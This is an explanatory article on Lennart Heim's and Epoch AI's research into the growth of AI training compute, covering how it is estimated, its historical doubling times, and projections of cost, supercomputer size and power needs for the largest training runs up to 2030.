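# Lennart Heim on the growth of AI training compute and the size of training runs by 2030

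## How training compute is measured, and the trend Heim helped to establish

Companies train a large AI model by running arithmetic steps on specialised chips for weeks or months. The total number of steps is the model's training compute. For the most demanding systems, it has grown by roughly twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since the 1950s. Much of the progress in AI has come from this growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, estimated in 2024 that larger scale accounts for about two-thirds of the last decade's improvement in language models. Lennart Heim, who researches computing power and AI policy, has published work since 2021 that measures this growth and projects how far it could go by 2030, most of it with co-authors.

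Heim studied computer engineering at RWTH Aachen and ETH Zürich, according to the OECD.AI profile *Lennart Heim*. According to *Forecasting Like a Pro*, a RAND interview with him, he worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in Oxford, and then at the American policy institute RAND from January 2024 to December 2025. GovAI lists him as an adjunct fellow, and in early 2026 The Wire China, a news magazine, described him as "an independent AI policy analyst". He also co-founded Epoch AI, worked there as a researcher, and co-wrote the paper behind its best-known trend. So when one of his forecasts agrees with an Epoch figure, both may well rest on the same database, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

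Heim began publicly forecasting compute in 2021 with *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts about what computing power contributes to AI and how its use might grow. "Transformative" AI would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In the RAND interview, Heim said, "When you see an exponential trend, that's when it's time to alert policymakers."

### Counting the arithmetic

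A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work and is easily confused with FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip or a supercomputer.

In Heim's and Epoch's work, training compute means the total FLOP of the final training run only. Developers often train a system several times to choose its settings, and their papers seldom report those trials. The published figures therefore understate the total compute that went into developing a model.

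Researchers usually express growth as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. A doubling time of six months means fourfold growth per year, and one of twelve months means twofold.

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) describes two ways of doing so, both of which OpenAI researchers had used before. One is to count the operations the model needs for each training example and multiply by the number of examples. The other is to calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each, the share of that speed the run achieved (the utilisation), and the duration of the run.

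An invented run shows how each works. Suppose a language model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and processes 2 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work backwards and correct the parameters. The count is then

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

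Now suppose the developer kept the model's size secret but disclosed that it used 4,000 chips for 29 days, or about 2.5 million seconds. Each chip has a theoretical speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the run achieved 40 per cent of it. The hardware method gives

4,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.5 × 10⁶) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The answers are certain to match because the inputs are invented. In real cases the inputs are less certain, and utilisation is often the least reliable. Epoch AI often had to assume a utilisation of 10 per cent, which would make the answer in this example four times too low. When a paper did not name its chips and its authors did not reply to questions, Epoch AI guessed the chip from the year of publication.

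Errors of this size do less harm here than they would in most fields, because training compute grows so fast. If it doubles every six months, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two misplaces a model by only six months on the trend line.

### Three eras, 123 systems

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, applied these methods to 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have experimental results, advance the state of the art and show some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable setting. Recent papers have had little time to gather citations, so the team relied on its own judgement for systems from 2020 onward. It warned that the dataset has biases and probably contains mistakes.

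The researchers used a log-linear regression, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each system's training compute plotted against its publication date. Growth by a constant factor per year appears as a straight line on this plot. The slope is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, and dividing 3.6 by it gives the doubling time in months. To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data and multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two. That range matched the disagreement they had seen when they applied both estimation methods to the same few papers. They excluded a few systems with unusually low compute, many of them from then-novel domains such as poker and hide-and-seek.

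The table gives the main results of Sevilla and colleagues, with the doubling times converted to growth per year.

| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | about 1.5 times |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | about 4.3 times |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | about 2.3 times |

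Before 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. Researchers in those decades were essentially just using better computers as they became available. After 2010, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) took off, training compute grew far faster than chips improved. Developers must have made up the difference with more chips, longer runs or better use of each chip, so any projection to 2030 has to consider money as well as technology.

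The paper's most robust finding is that growth in training compute accelerated around 2010. Dating the start of deep learning to 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes the doubling time afterwards, which is 5.6 or 5.7 months. Training compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems, while game-playing systems followed no consistent trend.

Epoch AI put the growth in training compute since 2010 at a factor of 10 billion. Doubling every six months accounts for only part of that growth, since 24 doublings in twelve years multiply compute by about 17 million. The remaining factor of roughly 600 is about the size of the jump from regular to large-scale models, so the 10 billion figure presumably compares an ordinary system from 2010 with the largest from 2022.

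### Why OpenAI had found 3.4 months

Before this paper, the standard figure came from *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI. They reported that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown about 11.5 times per year. Over five years, that doubling time multiplies compute by about 200,000, while the later paper's estimate of 5.7 months multiplies it by about 1,500.

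Amodei and Hernandez fitted a single trend to about 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues argued that this sample mixed two groups. In late 2015 large companies began to train systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary research models. A single line drawn from ordinary models in 2012 to these larger systems makes a one-time jump look like rapid, steady growth.

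The same reasoning explains an error in the opposite direction. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the most compute-intensive system of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Lyzhov's comparison started from an exceptional system, so growth would have seemed to stall with almost any later system. This explanation of both results is persuasive, but it depends on the large systems really having been a separate group.

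### Is there a separate large-scale trend?

The team first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced the selection. A model counted as large-scale if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of systems from about the same time, on a logarithmic scale. The team wrote that "there is room for alternative interpretations of the data", and said in their conclusion that they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale models and other systems. The slower growth of the large models is based on 16 data points, and the team acknowledged that it might be noise.

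Epoch AI reported that the trend stayed much the same under other thresholds for "large-scale." The team also separately analyzed record-setters, the systems that used more compute than any before them. The record doubled every 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016. From 2016 to 2022, it doubled every 7.5 months if two versions of AlphaGo are excluded, and noticeably more slowly if they are included. Because the apparent slowdown depends largely on those two systems, Sevilla and colleagues cautioned against relying on record-setters.

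The headline figure does not depend on this distinction. When the researchers fitted one line to all 98 systems from 2010 to 2022, the doubling time was 5.6 months, the same as for regular-scale systems over the same years. But the distinction does affect forecasts of the largest models, because over eight years compute grows about 800-fold at 2.3 times per year and more than 100,000-fold at 4.3 times per year.

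### How the estimate has held up

Epoch AI repeated the measurement in 2024, after Heim had moved to RAND, with three times as many compute estimates. It found that the training compute of notable models released between 2010 and May 2024 grew by a factor of 4.1 per year (90 per cent interval 3.7 to 4.6), almost exactly the 2022 result. For models released since February 2022 alone, the central estimate was 4.4, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, so the data from those two years were consistent with much slower or much faster growth.

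Epoch also replaced the disputed definition of a large-scale model with a "frontier" category, which included any model that ranked among the ten highest in training compute when it came out. This rule doesn't require judging by eye, and Epoch found it less sensitive to outliers. By this definition, frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.3 per year over the whole period, slowing to 4.2 per year after about 2018. Including the AlphaGo outliers lowers the later rate to 3.3.

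So the slowdown at the frontier that the 2022 paper tentatively reported seems to be real, but its growth estimate of 2.3 times per year was too low. Epoch's tentative explanation is that early deep learning experiments used much less compute than the available hardware allowed, so compute could grow quickly at first. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters of chips, and growth became harder.

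The training compute of notable language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, grew by 9.5 times per year from June 2017, faster than the overall trend. Epoch AI interpreted this mostly as catching up from a low starting point. After the largest language models reached the overall frontier around the middle of 2020, their growth slowed to about 5 times per year. Compute for the top models of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also grew at about that pace, while compute for Meta's grew somewhat faster.

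Epoch then checked the rates against known models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times per year from there implies a largest model of 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. For December 2023 the same rates imply 4 to 8 × 10²⁵, compared with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra. The 2022 paper's large-scale trend of 2.3 times per year fits less well. It implies a largest model of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in March 2023, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

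This test is easier to pass than it appears, because the rates come partly from the models they are supposed to predict, and the compute figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are Epoch's own estimates. Epoch AI therefore also estimated growth using only the data available in June 2020. The results ranged from 3.2 times per year for notable models to 6.9 times for frontier models. Extrapolated to GPT-4's release, those rates give roughly 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 falls within that range, but the range spans almost an order of magnitude after less than three years.

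Epoch could not rule out that compute growth in notable models was accelerating. It still recommended 4 to 5 times per year as the starting point for forecasts, before accounting for bottlenecks such as data, investment, electricity or chip supply.

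## The 2022 projection of the largest training run, and the limit set by cost

Training compute can't keep growing 4 to 5 times per year forever, so a forecast for 2030 depends on when growth slows. In *Projecting compute trends in Machine Learning* (2022), published by Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu, Heim and Jaime Sevilla assumed that training compute would keep doubling about every six months for some years and then return to its older pace of doubling about every 20 months, close to Moore's law. They called the time of this change the reversion date.

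### How long the fast growth could last

The fast trend has to end because developers fund much of it by raising their budgets, which cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. How soon it ends depends partly on how quickly computation gets cheaper. Heim and his co-authors reran Ryan Carey's 2018 analysis with their own growth rates and produced three scenarios.

| Scenario | Time for computing costs to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised AI chips | Fast growth continues for | Weight |
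|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very few | about 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | about 7 years | about 3 | about 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | about 6 | about 18 years | 0.05 |

The weights were best guesses. The weighted average of the three durations is 9.3 years, which puts the typical reversion date around 2031.

They then simulated 10,000 possible paths. For each path they re-estimated the fast and slow growth rates from a random resample of the historical data and drew a reversion date, R, from the weighted mix of scenarios. The growth rate in year t was a blend of the two rates:

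g(t) = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1 − w), where w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²)).

In 2022 the weight w is 1 and compute grows at the fast rate. As w falls smoothly towards 0, growth approaches the slow rate. The authors describe w as one half at the reversion date, but their formula gives about 0.61, so compute would still be doubling roughly every ten months at that point. Most of the slowdown comes after that date.

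For 2025, the median projection for the largest model was 10^25.90 FLOP, or about 8 × 10²⁵, with a range of 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. For 2030, it was 10^28.67, or about 5 × 10²⁸, with a range of 10^26.71 to 10^29.47. The 2030 median is about 90 times the bottom of its range, while the top is only about 6 times the median. The range is lopsided because an early reversion could cut growth sharply, but no scenario allowed growth much faster than the existing trend.

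Heim and co-authors wrote that "we present projections, not predictions". They naively extended 70 years of trends to see what those would imply, not to give their best guess. One reason they gave for doubting the result as a prediction was that Moore's law might break down over the next few decades, which would slow growth to below even the slow rate.

The projection used the growth rate of deep learning systems in general, not the slower 9.9-month doubling of large-scale models. A simple calculation, not taken from the article, shows the difference. If training runs started at 8 × 10²³ FLOP in 2022 and grew without slowing, doubling every 9.9 months would give about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030, and doubling every six months would give about 5 × 10²⁸, almost 80 times as much. The first result is near the bottom of the projected range, and the second is almost exactly the median.

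### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

The largest run of 2025 exceeded the projected range. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is nearly six times the projected median and more than three times the top of the range. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly the slower trend's value for 2030.

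These estimates could be far off. For Grok 4, Epoch AI relied largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". In its model database, Epoch AI treats even its "confident" estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three. But even if the estimate for Grok 3 is three times too high, the model still used about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the range.

Other developers stayed closer to the projection. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly below the median, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10²⁶, though it labels the second figure speculative. Without xAI, the projection would look very good. The simulation varied the growth rates and the reversion date but did not account for how far a single company might jump ahead of the trend, so the 2025 range was probably too narrow.

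The evidence for 2026 is less clear. An Epoch AI summary page that links to data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If growth had continued at about 5 times per year, the record would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026.

Secrecy may explain the gap, since Epoch has little data on closed models released after early 2025. A shortage of machines probably doesn't explain it, because Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could perform more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, nearly enough to train Grok 4.

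Developers may also have used their compute for work other than final training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5. Scaling up post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training phase, would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under strong market pressure. Its projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Heim's projections would miss this growth because they cover only final runs. Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

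### Is the 2030 figure physically possible?

Getting from Grok 4 to the 2022 median projection for 2030 would require training compute to grow by a factor of about 2.5 per year for five years, half the rate that Epoch AI reports for the recent past. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest technically feasible training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is roughly four times the 2022 median and within the 2022 projection's range. Reaching that size from Grok 4 would require growth by a factor of 3.3 per year.

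Epoch tested four constraints, assuming that a run could last two to nine months and that one developer could use only 10 to 40 per cent of the available chips and AI data centre power.

| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
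| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | delays within current chip clusters | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Only the low estimates for power would rule out a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch expected power to limit training runs first and chip production second.

Data was the most uncertain of the four. Epoch put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words and thought that images, video and audio might triple the usable supply. When Google published its language model PaLM in 2022, Heim asked on a forum how much further such models could already scale and said that data might be a bottleneck. By 2024 he was pointing to ways around a shortage, such as using more kinds of data or training a model on the same data several times.

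Latency is a more distant limit. A model must finish processing one batch of data before starting the next, and each pass through its layers takes a minimum amount of time. Developers can use larger batches to reduce the number of passes, but this helps less and less beyond a certain size. A very large model would then need more passes than the available time allows.

Growth from longer training runs may end sooner. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, compute growth could slow after 2027 unless developers make up for it with more chips.

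### Heim's warning about cost

In 2024, Epoch estimated that the chip cluster for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether anyone would invest that much was outside the scope of its analysis.

CSET's *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, had already made cost the central issue. It started from OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute and compared the extrapolated cost of training with US gross domestic product (GDP). The report concluded that the trend would become unsustainable before the end of the decade, even if the amount of compute per dollar doubled every two years.

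Heim made a similar argument that assumed slower growth and gave a later date. He warned in 2023 that around the mid-2030s, the hardware for training one frontier model could theoretically cost more than US GDP, according to the Fortune article *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). Heim told the magazine that before anyone spends 1 per cent of GDP on a single run, "the capabilities need to be quite good."

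It is easy to reconstruct where such a date comes from. Sevilla told Fortune that training costs were roughly tripling each year, because compute grew fourfold while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the training cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Starting from that figure in 2023,

cost in year t = $100 million × 3^(t − 2023).

This gives a cost of $219 billion in 2030, $18 trillion in 2034 and $53 trillion in 2035. US GDP is now a little over $30 trillion, so the cost of a run would exceed 1 per cent of GDP shortly after 2030 and the whole of GDP by about 2035.

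Small changes to the inputs change these figures a lot. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that training costs had grown 2.4 times per year since 2016 and estimated that GPT-4 cost about $40 million. They counted only the amortised cost of the chips, which covers the part of their working life that a run uses up. On their numbers, a run in 2030 would cost about $18 billion.

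Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel used growth rates close to theirs but a higher starting cost, and reached $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. In the version that World Commerce Review reprinted, Martens says the 2035 figure "does not look very plausible". Heim's warning should also be read as giving a date by which the trend must have broken, not as forecasting a run that costs as much as the US economy produces.

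Well before that date, developers might decide to spend less. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) projected by naive extrapolation that a run would cost 1 per cent of US GDP in 2032. The author's best guess, which allowed for slower growth in spending, was 2040, with a range of 2033 to 2062.

### Rental prices and hardware prices

Cost estimates also differ because researchers count different things. In 2022 Heim estimated that the final training run of PaLM would have cost $9 million to $17 million at commercial cloud prices. He also scaled the estimate up to a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters. Training it would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 5,200 times as much as PaLM, and would cost $47 billion to $88 billion at the same prices. On the roughly 6,000 chips Google used for PaLM, the run would take 912 years.

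Estimates based on hardware prices are often about ten times lower than those based on cloud prices, like Heim's. In its 2023 cost study, Epoch AI spread the purchase price of each chip over two years of use and counted only the share for the time the training run took. Cloud customers also pay for electricity, maintenance and the provider's profit, so Epoch AI treated cloud prices as an upper bound. Google, which designs its own chips, may pay less per hour than it charges its customers. The hardware method underestimates the cost because it leaves out electricity and the equipment that connects the chips.

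The gap was probably less than tenfold for PaLM itself. Minerva, which Google built by training PaLM further, was the most expensive model in Epoch's study at $3.27 million. Heim's range is about three to five times that cost.

None of this changes the GDP warning much, because if costs triple every year, a starting figure ten times too high brings the crossing date forward by only about two years. The two methods can also give the same result. For Grok 4, Epoch AI got $490 million both by multiplying 246 million chip-hours by rental prices of about $2 per hour and by adding up depreciation and electricity.

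Compared with the $40 million estimate for GPT-4, that is growth of about 2.9 times per year between March 2023 and July 2025, so costs did roughly triple each year up to Grok 4. Poleg's chart of Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier* runs to July 2026 and still shows only a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4. If costs had kept tripling for that extra year, they would have risen almost fortyfold.

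### Whether revenue can justify the spending

One reply to Heim is that a company can afford a very expensive model if the model earns enough. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year. If AI could do a substantial part of their work, investing trillions of dollars would make economic sense. Epoch AI suggested that one early sign would be a new model that brought in more than $20 billion within a year of its release.

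Revenue since then favours this reply. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Compute spending has also grown, by a factor of 4 per year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

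The largest known training run, Grok 4, cost an estimated $490 million, about 1 per cent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. If chips keep delivering about 30 per cent more computation per dollar each year, a run at the 2022 median for 2030 would have an amortised cost of about $12 billion, and one of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about $53 billion. The developer would still need access to a far more expensive cluster, but could use it for other work before and after the run. On these numbers, cost is unlikely to keep training runs below the 2022 median by 2030.

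Heim's argument is stronger when applied to the whole industry. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital expenditures in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that all AI capital spending would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, about 3 per cent of US GDP. It also estimated that this spending already took up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction.

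So far Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Together they probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, two companies that start with 20 per cent and grow a third faster than the rest would hold about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as total supply.

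To keep compute growing fourfold each year from then on, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, even with better chips. Epoch concluded that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP.

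## The largest AI supercomputer in 2030

The machines available for a training run limit its size. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), Heim and three co-authors projected how large the biggest machine would be by June 2030. They gathered public information on about 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025, measured how fast the leading ones had grown, and extended those trends. Three of the four authors, including Heim, listed Epoch AI as an affiliation.

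They defined an AI supercomputer as a set of AI chips on one continuous campus with at least 1 per cent of the speed of the fastest such machine at the time. They calculated growth rates using only the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

### From Colossus to 2030

The projection starts from xAI's Colossus in Memphis as it stood in March 2025 and multiplies each of its properties by the historical annual growth factor for each year that follows. The table's values for speed per chip and energy efficiency come from dividing other values in the table.

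| Property | Growth per year | 90% interval | Colossus, March 2025 | Projection, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.5 times | 2.4 to 2.7 | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.8 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.7 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times | 1.8 to 2.1 | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power capacity | 2.0 times | 1.6 to 2.2 | 300 MW | 9 GW |
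| Energy efficiency | 1.34 times | 1.25 to 1.43 | 0.7 trillion FLOP/s per watt | 2 trillion FLOP/s per watt |

More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to the growth in speed. Power grew more slowly than speed because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

Small differences in these growth rates make a large difference after five years. If power capacity doubled exactly once a year, the 2030 machine would need about 11 GW. The published figure of 9 GW fits the reported doubling time of 13 months. The low and high ends of the interval for power growth give roughly 3.5 GW and 19 GW.

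The projection also depends on its starting point. In June 2024 the leading machine in the dataset was a Meta cluster that needed 40 MW. Doubling that every year gives only 2.6 GW in June 2030. Colossus was a big jump, and the projection assumes that later machines will keep growing from its level. Pilz and colleagues call their method "simplistic" and say it can give only rough estimates.

Their data also have large gaps. They estimate that the data cover 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about 43 per cent of Meta's chips but less than 4 per cent of the chips Google designs for itself. Owners had reported the power needs of only 15 per cent of the systems. For the others, the researchers multiplied the rated power of the chips by about two to allow for other equipment, then added a margin for cooling. They expect their cost estimates to be accurate to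 within a factor of three.

Missing the largest systems would affect the growth rates, though missing small ones would hardly change them. Epoch AI has since estimated that a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had the computing power of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024. That is more than three times the size of the Meta cluster that was supposedly the largest in the world two months earlier. The intervals in the table reflect only the scatter among the systems the team found, so the real uncertainty is greater.

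### Longer training runs

Training compute grew 4 to 5 times each year, while the leading machines became only 2.5 times faster. Most of the difference came from developers running the machines for longer. The largest runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year.

Companies carry out nearly all the large runs, and their leading machines also grew faster than average, at 2.7 times per year compared with 1.9 for those of governments and universities. Multiplying 2.7 by 1.4 gives growth of 3.8 times per year, a little below the estimate of 4.2 for the largest models but within its interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Lower numerical precision accounts for some of the remaining gap. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and developers have begun to move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. If each company machine is measured at its fastest usable precision, the growth rate is 3.0, and multiplying that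 by 1.4 gives 4.2.

Runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate, because chips and training methods improve while a run is under way. A rival that starts later with better ones can finish at the same time with a better model. Suppose that a developer has a fixed release date and trains for L years, and that chips and methods together improve by a factor r per year. The value of the run is then proportional to

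L × r^(−L), which is greatest when L = 1 / ln r.

Epoch AI estimates that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three, and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Together these make r about 4.05, which gives a central estimate of about 8.6 months for the best duration, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening at the current pace, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

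Competition may stop them sooner, because companies that release a new model every few months have little reason to wait nine months for one run. GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days and Grok 3 for perhaps 120, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI.

Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as the computing power used for each run. If that power grows at the historical rate for company-owned supercomputers, training compute would grow about 3 times per year instead of 4 to 5. Developers have already begun to build faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and mid-2026, or grew about 3.3 times per year. Even at that rate, training compute would grow more slowly than it did before.

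### What the 2030 machine could train

Pilz and colleagues did not convert their 2030 machine into a training run, but the calculation is short. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would perform

(2 × 10²²) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

A nine-month run would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The previous figure is about one and a half times the 2022 median of 10^28.67, and the nine-month figure equals Epoch's 2024 estimate of the largest feasible run. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it adds little new evidence because all three projections extend similar trends from overlapping data.

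The 100-day figure is the better guide for runs finished by the end of 2030, because a nine-month run that began when the machine opened in June 2030 would end in March 2031.

Even the lower figure assumes that one developer uses the whole machine for one run. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If that ratio holds, the largest run of 2030 would use between 7 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, below the 2022 median. But xAI came much closer to using its whole machine. Training Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about two-thirds of what all 200,000 Colossus chips could do in 100 days.

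### Chips, money and electricity

Pilz and colleagues thought the chips and the money could probably be found. Two million chips would be 1 to 27 per cent of production in 2030, depending on how fast factories expand. The hardware would cost $200 billion, and the buildings about $90 billion more. They pointed to spending plans for 2025 of $80 billion at Microsoft and more than $100 billion at Amazon, and to OpenAI's Stargate project, which was to spend up to $500 billion over four years. The case has since become stronger, because the largest cloud companies expect to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026.

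They were more doubtful about electricity. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no known industrial site used even several gigawatts. They thought 2 GW in 2028 was probably feasible, but a 9 GW campus two years later would face severe difficulties getting permits and equipment, and perhaps local opposition. Pilz and Heim had reached a similar figure, 8 GW for one location, in a RAND report earlier that year.

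The EPRI white paper, published in August 2025, forecast that the largest single training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. It derived the growth in power from the growth in training compute:

power growth = compute growth / (duration growth × efficiency growth).

The forecast assumed that training compute would keep growing about 4.2 times per year, while hardware became 33 to 52 per cent more efficient and training runs 10 to 20 per cent longer each year. Random draws from these ranges gave power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times per year, with a median of 2.6. The fitted trend stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, so these rates would bring it to between 4 GW and 16 GW by 2030, with a median of about 9.5 GW.

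That is very close to the 9 GW that Pilz and colleagues forecast, although Epoch AI staff worked on both forecasts. EPRI's range is also for a training run, which could draw on several sites, while the 9 GW is for one campus. The upper part of EPRI's range depends on developers responding to the limit on how long training runs can last by building bigger clusters. If they accept slower growth in compute instead, power needs would grow at closer to the historical rate of 2.2 times per year and reach about 4 GW. Epoch AI noted in its summary that the forecast does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much electricity.

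### Training across several sites

Both groups expected developers to get around local power limits by spreading runs over several locations. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and OpenAI reportedly did something similar for GPT-4.5. Sites training the same model must frequently exchange updates to its parameters. According to EPRI, signals travel fast enough for this to work in principle over thousands of miles, but longer delays make training less efficient, and the sites need a lot of fibre-optic cable between them.

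The distance between sites also determines which power problem the developer avoids. Google has reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart, which gets around the limit of a single grid connection, but such sites may still depend on the same regional power supply. Spreading out a training run does not reduce the cost of the chips.

Pilz and colleagues concluded that researchers may eventually have to track each company's total computing power instead of its largest machine. If so, their 2030 projection will be less useful for estimating the size of the largest training run, even if it proves accurate.

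### The largest sites of 2026

If the leading site's power doubled every year from 300 MW in March 2025, it would reach about 1 GW at the end of 2026. The paper's rounded projections are slightly lower, at 600 MW in June 2026 and 1 GW in June 2027.

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked these sites as the five largest by the power capacity of their computing equipment. The last column gives each site's computing power as the equivalent number of H100 chips.

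| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The leading site is therefore ahead of the trend, and by more than it first appears, because Pilz and colleagues included cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 per cent. On that basis Colossus 2 needs 1.5 to 1.9 GW, which puts it roughly seven to eleven months ahead. Epoch's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size would still leave Colossus 2 at or above 1 GW. Its computing power is also about 1.5 times the trend value.

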